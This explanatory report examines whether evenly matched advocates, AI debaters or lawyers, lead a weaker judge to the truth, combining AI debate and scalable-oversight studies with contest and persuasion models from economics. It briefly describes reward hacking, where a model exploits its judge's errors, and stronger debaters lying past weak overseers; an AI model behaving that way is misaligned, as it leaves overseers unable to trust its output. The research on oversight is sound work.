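# Whether equally capable AI advocates lead a judge to the truth

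## What the question asks

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, often less capable than either, decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise machines whose work they cannot check unaided. The proposal relies on the debaters being "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Courts face a similar worry when a rich client can hire a better lawyer than a poor one. This report asks whether matched strength is also enough to lead the judge to the truth. Economists, legal scholars and AI researchers disagree about the answer.

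### Two programs before a judge

In one experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), a language model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The program had to build a tree, which is a branching network of nodes, with a given number of nodes and subtree sizes that add up to a given total. For n nodes the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n, so it accepted some impossible requests. When the judge, a weaker model, saw only the program, it worked through the examples that came with the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program.

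The experimenters then had the stronger model play both defender and critic of the program. The critic pointed to the 2n − 1 limit. The judge worked out the limit again, tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, saw that the tree had a total of 5, and rejected the program.

The same arrangement can also fail. With a different pair of models, the critic correctly noticed that a program gave a wrong output when the input was zero, though it misreported what the program printed. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99. In each case a single model argued both sides, so the sides were equally capable, yet the judge was right only in the first.

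In this report, an *advocate* is a person or AI system that argues for an assigned side, whether or not that side is correct. Elasky and colleagues let their critic accept the program, which makes it closer to a second examiner. A critic told to attack every program would be fully an advocate. The *judge* is the person, panel or model that hears the advocates and decides. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct side. If each side is equally likely to be correct, a coin toss has an accuracy of 50%.

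Arguing before a judge in this way is an *adversarial procedure*. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) describes this as a procedure where the parties develop the facts and a passive decision maker rules on what they present. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the judge or an official leads the search for evidence. For the tree program, the judge would write and run the test cases without waiting for a critic. Scholars disagree about which procedure works better. In a well-known 1988 exchange, Richard Posner defended the adversarial system and Gordon Tullock defended the inquisitorial one. Parisi treats the two as ends of a continuous scale. The tree case falls between them, because the judge took a hint from the critic and then built a test that neither side had run.

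### Debate, consultancy and the supervision of stronger systems

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually change this rule. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, the researchers assigned each debater an answer so that one would always argue for the wrong answer and they could count how often it won.

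Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge, who in many versions can ask it questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran each consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so that the judge could not do better by assuming the consultant was honest. Any difference between debate and consultancy then comes from having an opponent. Elasky and colleagues preferred to let the consultant defend its own answer, arguing that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look worse than it is.

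The question matters in practice for *scalable oversight*, methods by which weaker supervisors check the work of stronger AI systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, and a judge's mistakes then do lasting damage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. As a remedy, they train a single model to play both sides of a debate. Developers can therefore have equally capable advocates with little extra effort, while courts can only approximate this. They need to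 know whether such advocates lead a judge to the truth.

### What "equal" can mean

*Parity* means that the two opposing advocates are equally capable. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between them. Neither term refers to the judge's capability.

An advocate's capability combines skill, resources and information. Skill is how well an advocate uses a given amount of time and material to win. Two lawyers of equal skill are still unequal if one has ten times the budget. So are two copies of one AI model if only one may draft sixteen versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used this method, among others, to make stronger debaters from the same model. Information can also differ, since a company sued over a faulty product knows what its engineers wrote to each other and the plaintiff may not.

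Using two copies of one model ensures only that the advocates are equally skilled. The contest may still be uneven, because one role may be harder than the other. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic had exactly the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as its opponent, yet it won almost every debate until the researchers limited its word count.

The gap between the advocates and the judge is separate from all of these. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters throughout but varied the judges, from human non-experts and small open models to commercial models not far behind the debaters. Khan and colleagues created the gap with information alone, by letting both debaters read a story that the judge could not. They note that this is only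 one way a future model may be stronger than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports results at a "gap" of 400 points, but that gap is between an overseer and the system it oversees, so it does not show how evenly matched two debaters are.

### Putting numbers on a contest

Economists describe contests with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts, and sometimes the merits, into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest version each side's chance is its share of the total effort, so a litigant who puts in three times as much as the opponent wins three times in four. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, also give a version with weights:

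$$p_1 = \frac{a_1 e_1}{a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the first side's chance of winning, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two sides' efforts, and a larger weight $a$ gives a side a higher chance of winning for the same effort. If the weights and efforts are equal, each side's chance is one half, however long they work. A side can have a larger weight because it has a better lawyer or a better case. Much of the disagreement about parity is over how much of the weight comes from the case.

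AI researchers more often use an *Elo rating*, a skill score, familiar from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A player who leads by $d$ points has a winning chance of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 10 times in 11, and equal ratings mean winning half the time. (The two formulas agree if one writes effort as 10 to the power of rating/400 and sets the weights equal.)

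Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, one for when it argued for the correct answer and one for when it argued for the incorrect answer. The difference measures the *truth advantage*, which is how much more likely an advocate is to win when assigned the correct side, with skill and effort held equal. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports the same difference as the "correct answer advantage". When two copies of one model debate with the same resources and balanced roles, the sides differ only in which one has the correct answer, so the truth advantage determines the judge's accuracy. A truth advantage of zero gives 50% accuracy, 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%.

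### Fairness, accuracy and convergence

The claim that equal advocates lead to the truth may mean any of three things, and simple calculations on the Elo scale show how much these differ. The calculations assume that an advocate's skill and the advantage of arguing for the truth can be added together in Elo points, which may not hold for real judges.

The most modest claim is that parity removes the bias toward the stronger side, which is true almost by definition. But parity does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Suppose that the truth makes no difference to a judge and that one advocate leads the other by 400 Elo points. The stronger advocate wins 10 cases in 11 whatever the merits, while two equal advocates would each win half. If the stronger advocate is on the correct side half the time, accuracy is 50% in both cases.

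A stronger claim is that parity raises accuracy. This requires that arguing for the truth give an advocate some advantage. If that advantage is 100 points and the capability gap is still 400 points, the judge decides correctly about 95% of the time when the stronger advocate is right and only 15% of the time when it is wrong, an average of 55%. With equally capable advocates, the judge decides correctly 64% of the time, which is an improvement but still leaves errors in more than a third of cases.

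Only the last claim, that accuracy approaches 100% as both sides grow stronger together, is convergence on truth. It requires the truth advantage to keep growing as the advocates improve. If the advantage stays at 100 points while both sides go from novices to superhuman debaters, accuracy stays at 64%. Reaching 99% takes an advantage of about 800 points. An experiment in which equal debaters beat a consultant, or in which accuracy climbs and then levels off, supports debate but is not evidence of convergence.

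### Three views and where they part

The optimistic view is that the better case wins when the advocates are equally strong, because each can expose the other's errors and, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the judge's accuracy should rise as both advocates grow stronger together.

Sceptics expect that if both advocates improve equally, the improvements will cancel out, so each side's chance of winning will stay the same while spending on lawyers or computing rises.

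On the third view, equal capability helps only to the extent that being right makes a case easier to argue. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models lawsuits in a similar way, with a formula in which success depends on both the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort.

Four points divide them.

1. Whether truth has an advantage before the judge in question. Optimists assume that it does, sceptics that it is too small to matter. Holders of the conditional view want to measure it, and expect different answers for different judges and different kinds of dispute.
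2. Whether that advantage grows with capability. A more capable advocate is better at exposing a false argument and also better at building one. Convergence depends on which of these abilities improves faster, as the judge sees it.
3. Whether the stronger side tends to be right. If good lawyers choose good cases, a capability gap carries information about the merits and parity throws it away. Suppose the stronger advocate leads by 400 points and is right nine times in ten. A judge who responds to nothing but strength is then correct in about 83% of cases, and making the advocates equal would bring that judge down to 50%.
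4. What the contest costs. Economists use the word "rent" for a prize that exists however much people spend on winning it, and *rent dissipation* for the share of the prize that the contestants together spend on trying to win it. Two firms that each spend $25,000 fighting over $100,000 have dissipated half of it. More accurate verdicts might justify the expense, but if accuracy has not moved, the $50,000 has bought nothing that a coin toss between equals would not have supplied.

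## The case that equal advocates bring out the truth

Lawyers were making this case long before economists formalized it. Its best-known statement is a 1958 report by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall, written for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. Fuller and Randall first describe someone investigating a dispute alone. Early on, the evidence seems to fit a familiar pattern, and the investigator gives the case a label. The label is at first a guide to what to look for next, but it soon becomes a conclusion, because evidence that fits it makes a strong impression and evidence that doesn't fit gets less attention. This can happen even to a careful and unprejudiced person. Two advocates, each committed to a different reading, keep the judge from settling on one before hearing the best case for both. The judge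 of the tree program made much the same mistake as the lone investigator when it had no critic to hear.

Fuller also thought that a judge could not do the advocates' work for them, according to Agmon's *Undercutting Justice* (2021). To understand each party's case fully, the judge would have to sympathise with it and then distrust the conclusions that sympathy had led to. Agmon calls this the "division of labour" argument. He distinguishes it from an "invisible hand" argument, in which each side thinks only of winning and presents the best case it can, the biases cancel out, and the judge gets the best materials for finding the truth.

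Only the invisible-hand argument depends on the advocates being equal. Agmon concedes that dividing the labour may still be worthwhile when they are unequal. But keeping two readings open does not show the judge which is right. That requires some reason why the true reading should look better at the end, which economists have tried to supply.

### When silence gives a party away

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties know the facts and can prove them, and may withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

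In a simple example, a machine has injured a worker, who sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer was not at fault, half at fault or wholly at fault. The judge thinks the three are equally likely and wants to award $0, $50,000 or $100,000 accordingly. A maintenance file shows which is true, and whoever has it can produce it or say nothing.

Suppose first that only the manufacturer appears, and that the judge considers why it might stay silent. A manufacturer that was not at fault produces the file and pays nothing. The judge therefore infers from silence that the manufacturer was half or wholly at fault, which would make the average award $75,000. A manufacturer that was half at fault does better to produce the file and pay $50,000, so only one that was wholly at fault has a reason to hide it. The judge can work this out too, so she awards $100,000 when the manufacturer stays silent. She gets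 every case right without hearing an opponent. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant issues and what the parties want.

A different judge might read nothing into silence and award the average, $50,000, when nobody produces the file. A manufacturer who was wholly at fault would then keep quiet and save half the damages. But if the worker also has the file, the worker will produce it in that case. Any wrong award is either too high, which hurts the manufacturer, or too low, which hurts the worker. Whichever side it hurts can correct it by producing the file, so the judge doesn't need to be suspicious of silence.

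This is the adversary tradition's argument with its premises stated, and it fails if any of them is false. If both parties benefit from withholding the same information, having a second party does not help an unsophisticated judge learn it. Milgrom and Roberts say that competition is not generally enough to lead such a judge to the truth.

A more common difficulty is evidence that only one side could have. Suppose that only the manufacturer keeps the file and that in half of all cases the file is lost. Even a sceptical judge can no longer tell whether a silent manufacturer is hiding the file or has lost it. The silent manufacturers now include those who lost the file (half of all cases, with average damages of $50,000) and those who were wholly at fault and are hiding it (a sixth of all cases). The judge's best award when the manufacturer is silent is $62,500, which is $37,500 too little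 if the manufacturer is hiding full fault and $12,500 too much, on average, if the file really was lost. Giving the worker an equally good lawyer cannot fix this unless the lawyer has some way of getting the file.

### Claims that nobody can check

Advocates also make claims that no file can confirm or refute. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models sources who can lie but suffer more for bigger lies, for example through lost reputation or legal risk. A judge chooses between two actions, and one source, who knows the facts, favours the first. Sanesi and Vaccari examine whether the judge gains from adding a second source who knows the same facts and favours the other action.

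In the equilibrium they study, both sources tell the truth when the facts clearly favour one action. In close cases, near the point where the right decision changes, each mixes truth with exaggeration. A rival therefore exposes some of the first source's distortions but adds some of its own. The judge gains on balance if lying costs the rival enough. She also gains if the two sources have equal and opposite biases and the same cost of lying, so equality itself helps her in this case.

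Whether a second advocate helps depends on how the judge treats a lone source. Games of this kind have many equilibria, and Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to select one with and without the rival. Without that rule, one source can be better than two, because a sufficiently sceptical judge extracts almost all the information from a single source and can be worse off when a second joins. So for claims that can't be checked, the case for two equal advocates is strongest when the judge would otherwise be too trusting.

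### Who searches harder

In the examples so far, the advocates already know the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines who would work to find them. In the model, someone must choose between two causes and the status quo. Investigators may find evidence for either cause, but if they find evidence for both, it cancels out and the status quo stands. The person who hires the investigators cannot observe their effort and can pay them only according to the final decision.

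Suppose a search for evidence supporting one cause takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. With two rival advocates, each wins if its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about $4,760 for winning is just enough to make searching worthwhile, and the expected total payment to both advocates is $2,000.

A single neutral investigator has to search on behalf of both causes. Finding nothing and finding evidence on both sides lead to the same decision, the status quo, so the employer cannot reward a thorough search that ends in balance. The investigator earns a bonus only when the evidence is one-sided. Searching for one cause gives a 30% chance of a bonus, and searching for both raises it to only 42%. If the second search costs the investigator another $1,000, the bonus must be about $8,330 to make it worthwhile, which brings the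 employer's expected bill to $3,500 for the same information. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to the chance of a bonus, so no bonus would be large enough to induce it. An investigator who did find evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

Partisans have an advantage in this model because agents are paid according to the outcome. An employer who could observe and reward the evidence itself would not face the same problem. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, allows payment for information as well as for decisions and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

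Equal capability matters because an advocate's incentive to search depends on its rival's success rate. If the bonus stays at $4,760 but one advocate's chance of finding evidence doubles to 60%, the other wins only 12% of the time. Its expected bonus is then about $570, less than the $1,000 cost of searching, so it doesn't search. A capability gap can thus keep the judge from seeing evidence the weaker advocate would have found, even if nobody lies or hides a document.

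### Whether another advocate can do harm

In an example that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, a prosecutor can choose what to investigate but cannot conceal which test he ran. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor chooses a forensic test that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the test works, but she convicts all 60 people it incriminates because each is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent.

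A defence lawyer who can order a further test on those 60 has good reason to do so, since a perfect test would free 30 of them. The prosecutor can add tests too but cannot undo the defence's. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, derive a general result from this asymmetry. An outcome cannot last if some advocate would rather the judge knew more, because that advocate can provide the extra information alone. Adding advocates, or setting their interests further apart, therefore never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. The judge learns everything if some of the advocates have strictly opposed interests and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in her beliefs.

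This depends on the demanding assumption that each advocate can, alone and at no cost, move the judge to any more informative state of knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such a setting "Blackwell-connected". The advocates must therefore have unlimited power to investigate, as well as being equal. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) obtains full revelation under weaker assumptions, from opposed advocates whose tests are independent of each other, but only if the advocates' payoffs are "globally nonlinear". In a standard model, this requires a different best decision for every possible state of the world. A court with two verdicts does not meet this condition if there are a dozen possible accounts of what happened.

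When subjects played a persuasion game of this type in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender raised the total information revealed and the receiver's payoff. The first sender also relied less on a noisy signal than a sender with no rival did. The senders still did not reveal full information. The experimenters fitted a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would lower their payoffs more.

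Costs damage the result more than mistakes do. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) return to advocates who can hide evidence but not fake it. Each advocate has different, imperfect evidence, and sometimes none. If presenting evidence is expensive, as it usually is in litigation, adding an advocate can leave the judge worse off, even if the new advocate's interest is opposed to the first's.

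An advocate with mildly helpful evidence must decide whether to pay to present it. If the advocate stays silent, the judge will think worse of the case than the evidence warrants. But the advocate expects whatever the rival presents to move the judge, on average, back toward what the advocate believes is the truth. Silence therefore does less harm than it would without a rival, so the advocate doesn't pay to present the evidence. Each side discloses less than it would alone, and the judge can lose more information this way than the second advocate adds.

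The effect reverses when concealment carries a penalty, such as a fine for withholding documents. Each advocate's disclosure then encourages the other's, and adding an advocate always helps the judge. Whether two equal advocates inform her better than one can therefore depend on whether the rules place the greater burden on disclosing evidence or on concealing it.

### AI providers with different aims

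*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) extends the argument to a person who consults several AI models, none of which shares her aims. In one example, a doctor uses diagnostic models that each come from a drug company. Each model favors good treatment, other things being equal, but also favors its owner's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out and the models' aims average to the doctor's own.

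The exact condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

$$\sup_{a,\,y}\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the user's action, $y$ is the true state of the world, $U_i$ is provider $i$'s utility and $u$ is the user's. The utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The user's utility, up to the constant $c$, then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the "convex hull" of the providers' utilities, which is the set of their weighted averages.

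The second condition is that it must not matter which provider gives the user full help. This holds whenever a perfectly aligned provider could teach her the best action, because she will then take that action no matter who taught it to her. When both conditions hold, in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider gains by changing its policy alone) she does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

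The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the policy of a perfectly aligned model. The switch would have the same effect whichever provider made it, so the weighted average of all the providers' gains from it cannot be positive either. Because the weighted average of their utilities is nearly the user's own utility, she could also gain almost nothing from the switch. She therefore already has nearly everything a perfectly aligned model would give her.

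This theorem does not cover debaters who care only about winning. If each of two debaters gets a utility of 1 when the judge picks its side and 0 otherwise, any weighted average of their utilities depends only on the verdict, while the judge's utility depends on whether the verdict is correct. No choice of weights brings $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the guarantee allows a loss of $2\varepsilon \geq 1$, which makes it empty on a scale from 0 to 1. The drug companies' models avoid this problem because each model's utility also depends on whether the patient gets well. The result therefore supports competition between biased advisers more than it supports contests between pure advocates.

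All the providers in this model also see the same information. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina and colleagues let each provider know different things. Their guarantee then covers only what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve with the information that all the providers share, and doesn't extend to evidence that only one of them holds. The paper also considers many users with different aims. If each provider must offer all of them the same AI model, some equilibria reveal almost nothing useful.

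Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, show why private knowledge gives even two equally matched sellers a reason to bluff. Each seller knows only whether their own product is good, and all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely. The buyer chooses the product more likely to be good, provided it has at least a 50% chance of being good. If both sellers are honest and the buyer splits ties equally, each makes a sale three times in eight. If one seller instead always claims to have a good product while the other stays honest, the bluffer makes a sale whenever the rival admits to a bad product, which is half the time.

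The sellers stay honest if both products are good often enough, because a bluffer then loses too many of the sales that a credible claim would have won. Otherwise, the buyer has to commit to a rule in advance. Under the rule that Teja and colleagues propose, the chance of buying from a seller rises with the probability that their product is good, with an allowance for cases where both products are good. In the example, this cuts the bluffer's sales to three in eight, so bluffing gains nothing. The buyer must follow the rule even when, after hearing the sellers, she would rather buy the product more likely to be good. Since the sellers in this model are equal from the start, it is the judge who has to change to keep them honest.

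### Equal and good enough

The models require much more than equality, and Agmon reaches a similar conclusion about courts. He argues that the invisible hand works only if each side presents the best available case and the two cases are of similar quality. Representation must therefore be both equal and sufficient. (Strictly, he asks for an equal opportunity for each, since lawyers will always differ a little in talent and make mistakes.) When both parties are too poor to prepare a proper case, Agmon compares the trial to a coin toss, which is fair to both but gives no reason to expect the right result.

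Agmon uses this point against the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued in 1988 that in some disputes between rich and poor, courts should reduce the rich party's legal resources to match the poor party's. An advantage of this proposal is that the limit suits the case. But Agmon replies that if the poor party cannot afford an adequate lawyer, levelling down leaves the judge with two inadequate lawyers. He would add a state-funded minimum that varies with the type of case, and level down only above it.

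Agmon argues that levelling down benefits the poorer party in an adversarial contest, because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. This is his answer to the familiar objection that levelling down takes something from one person and benefits nobody. He also rejects the idea that judges could make up the difference by helping the weaker side, because they would then be arguing a case and judging it at once, which Fuller thought no one person could do.

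The injured worker's case shows that equally capable advocates may still not be capable enough to lead the judge to the truth. Suppose the judge infers nothing from silence and each side has some chance of finding the file. She awards $50,000 by default, so she always gets half-fault cases right. She gets no-fault cases right when the manufacturer finds the file and full-fault cases right when the worker does. If the manufacturer finds it 90% of the time and the worker 10%, she makes the right award in 67% of all cases, and most of her mistakes hurt the worker. If each finds it 50% of the time, her mistakes hurt both sides equally, but she is still right in 67% of cases. Starting again from 90% and 10%, lowering the manufacturer's chance to match the worker's reduces her accuracy to 40%, while raising the worker's to match the manufacturer's increases it to 93%.

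In this example, equality improves accuracy no more than better equipping either side would. Once someone produces the files, nobody can dispute them, so a rich party cannot persuade the judge to disbelieve what she has read. Agmon's case for equality is strongest where the facts or the law are open to argument and the better lawyer can exploit that.

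## The case that equal advocates cancel out and raise the cost

Gordon Tullock, an economist with a law degree, expected opposing lawyers to spend much of their effort undoing each other's work. He argued this in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1975) and for more than twenty years afterward. Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock’s Critique of the Common Law*, quotes a numerical version. In an average American case, Tullock supposes, each side provides 45% of the resources and the government provides 10%. One side is in the wrong, so 45% of the resources go into misleading the court and 55% into reaching the right answer. In an inquisitorial court, he supposes, the government provides 90% and each party 5%, so 95% of the resources go into reaching the right answer. He expected the inquisitorial court to be more accurate.

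The two sides in this example are already equal, yet only 55% of the spending serves the truth. If both sides double their spending while the court's budget stays the same, that share falls to 53%. But Tullock made up the percentages, and he admitted that his faith in European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics. His comparison also treats a dollar spent misleading the judge as being as effective as a dollar spent informing her, which amounts to assuming that the truth advantage is zero.

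Tullock's other complaint was about cost. In a passage that Zywicki quotes, he argued that whatever a litigant gains by spending more, the opponent loses, and that neither side counts the other's loss when deciding how much to spend. A plaintiff can question a company's executives for hours without paying for their time, and neither party pays the full cost of the jurors and witnesses. Tullock predicted that a lawsuit would cost about as much in total as the amount at stake, and thought a coin toss would be better value. In his introduction to Tullock's *Law and Economics* (2005), Charles Rowley adds that a party that believes it is in the wrong has a strong incentive to spend more, because spending more makes an accurate verdict less likely.

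### What two sides spend

Tullock's 1980 model of a contest shows how much of this follows from simple assumptions. Two sides compete for a prize worth $V$. They put in efforts $x$ and $y$, which cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per unit, and the first side wins with probability $x/(x+y)$. A unit of effort might be a page of good argument. At the same hourly rate, a lawyer who writes that page in a quarter of the time has a quarter of the unit cost, so a lower unit cost can represent greater capability.

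The first side's expected profit is

$$\frac{x}{x+y}V - c_1x$$

It adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for the other side, gives

$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}V = c_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x}{(x+y)^2}V = c_2$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $c_1x = c_2y$. The two sides therefore spend the same amount of money, even if one gets far more argument for it. Adding the equations gives a total effort of $x+y = V/(c_1+c_2)$. Combining the two results, each side spends

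$$\frac{c_1c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}V$$

and the first side wins with probability $c_2/(c_1+c_2)$.

If the costs are equal, each side spends a quarter of the prize. In a case worth $100,000, each spends $25,000 and wins half the time, for an expected profit of $25,000. Both would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin, for an expected profit of $50,000 each. But if only one side stopped spending, it would be certain to lose. The two sides together spend half the prize, which is a great deal but only half of what Tullock predicted for lawsuits.

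If one side is four times as efficient as the other, each spends only $16,000. The table gives the results for a $100,000 case.

| Stronger side's efficiency relative to the weaker | Each side spends | Total spent | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $25,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 2 times | $22,200 | $44,400 | 67% |
| 4 times | $16,000 | $32,000 | 80% |
| 10 times | $8,300 | $16,500 | 91% |

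Total spending is highest when the advocates are equal, so a court that equalizes them raises it. This is true whether the court levels up or down, because spending depends only on the ratio of the two sides' costs. If a page costs one side $1,000 and the other $4,000, the parties spend $32,000 and the judge receives 20 pages. Levelling up by cutting the weaker side's cost to $1,000 gives her 50 pages, and levelling down by raising the stronger side's cost to $4,000 gives her 12.5. Either way, the parties spend $50,000. Levelling up, which Agmon prefers, would at least give the judge more argument for the same money, if she can learn anything from it.

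Under the same formula, halving both sides' unit costs leaves their spending unchanged and doubles the volume of argument. If AI cut the cost of a page to a hundredth for everyone, equal sides would still spend $25,000 each, and the judge would have a hundred times as much to read. The model does not include the cost of the judge's time.

This holds only where the parties choose how much to spend. A developer who runs an AI debate pays for both sides and can limit the number of rounds and words. Courts can set limits too. In the $100,000 case, a cap of $10,000 a side would save $30,000 in total and still give each equal party a 50% chance of winning. A more active judge would also reduce spending. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017) add such a judge to Tullock's contest in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics*. If half the weight in the verdict comes from the judge's own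 inquiry, the parties' efforts matter half as much, and two equal parties each spend an eighth of the stake instead of a quarter. So even if Tullock is right about the waste, it doesn't follow that advocates should be unequal.

### Why close cases cost the most

*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) gives a simple account of how a judge decides, which Tullock's formula does not. The judge compares the number of arguments on each side and gives one side a head start for the merits. Chance factors, such as her background and biases, also affect her decision. Small chance influences are more common than large ones, so an extra argument is most likely to change the verdict when the two sides are nearly level. In one version of the model, an extra argument raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 73% when the sides are level, but only from 95% to 98% when that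 side is already three arguments ahead.

Katz calls the side more likely to win the "favourite" and the other side the "underdog". When the underdog spends more, the case becomes closer, so the favourite gains more from each argument and spends more too. The underdog cuts back when the favourite spends more, because the case becomes more one-sided. In this model, then, only the underdog's spending provokes the other side to spend more, though lawyers often claim that all spending does.

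When the merits are even, a special case of Katz's model gives Tullock's formula again, which can be used to calculate the size of these responses. In the $100,000 case with equal unit costs, a side's best reply to an opponent who spends $4,000 is to spend $16,000. If the opponent spends $9,000, the best reply rises to $21,000. It peaks at $25,000, when the opponent also spends $25,000, then falls to $21,000 when the opponent spends $49,000 and $16,000 when the opponent spends $64,000.

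In *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, Nti (1999) finds a similar pattern when the two sides value the prize differently. Giving the underdog more to win makes both sides work harder, while giving the favourite more to win discourages the underdog. Helping a weaker party catch up may therefore cost more than the help itself, because the stronger party works harder in response.

Katz also shows that unequal stakes have the same effect on a contest as unequal costs. Suppose that losing the injured worker's $100,000 claim would cost the manufacturer another $300,000 in similar claims. Even if their lawyers are equally good and charge the same, the manufacturer spends $64,000, the worker spends $16,000, and the manufacturer wins 80% of the time.

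Merits matter in this model mainly because they affect how close a case is. If the merits clearly favour one of two equal advocates, both spend less than they would in an even case. Spending is highest when the advocates and the merits are both evenly matched, which is also when a judge is most likely to need help. But a party with the better case can still be the underdog if its opponent has enough other advantages. Giving the underdog extra help would then make the contest closer and more expensive.

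### How much effort decides

Some judges respond more strongly than others to a difference in effort. Economists represent this with an exponent $R$. If the two sides put in efforts $x$ and $y$, the first wins with probability $x^R/(x^R+y^R)$. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins two times in three if $R$ is 1, and four times in five if $R$ is 2.

*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that equal sides each spend $R/4$ of the prize. Together they spend a quarter of it if $R$ is one half, half if $R$ is 1, and all of it if $R$ is 2. Tullock's prediction of total waste thus requires a judge who is quite sensitive to effort. At $R=3$ the formula would have the two sides spend 150% of the prize, but nobody would enter such a contest, since they would lose nothing by staying out. The paper proves that the sides instead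 randomize their spending, and that on average the total never exceeds the prize.

A judge who pays closer attention to the advocates' efforts therefore makes equal advocates work harder, and each still wins half the time. This result is awkward for anyone who hopes a more responsive judge will make debate work better, but it depends on her responding only to the amount of effort. If she became more responsive to good evidence instead, the side that had it would win more often.

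All these contests compare the two efforts as a ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the ratio form has an odd consequence, which is that the sides can never be at peace. If both spend nothing, each has a 50% chance, but a single dollar from either would raise its chance to 100%. Nor can one side simply give up. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the difference between the efforts matters:

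$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-y)}}$$

Here $k$ measures how much a given lead in effort counts, and a side that does nothing still has some chance of winning.

In one of Hirshleifer's examples, $k$ is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. We can read this as a $100,000 prize, with each unit of effort costing $1,000. A side's first unit of effort raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about $1,000. That only matches the cost, so neither side has a reason to begin. Two equal advocates then spend nothing, and each wins half the time.

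If one side's unit cost falls to $250, the effect is the same as in a case Hirshleifer works out, where one side values the prize four times as much as the other. The stronger side puts in about 66 units of effort, which cost about $16,500, and wins 93% of the time. The weaker side still does nothing, because resisting would cost more than it gained. Neither side spent anything when they were equally capable, so the capability gap increases spending here, the opposite of its effect in the ratio form.

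If the weaker side's cost also falls to $250, the two sides still fight, because a unit of effort worth $1,000 now costs a quarter of that. The earlier prediction that cheaper argument leaves spending unchanged also fails here. Cheap AI advocates could raise total spending by making it worthwhile to fight over disputes that people used to leave alone.

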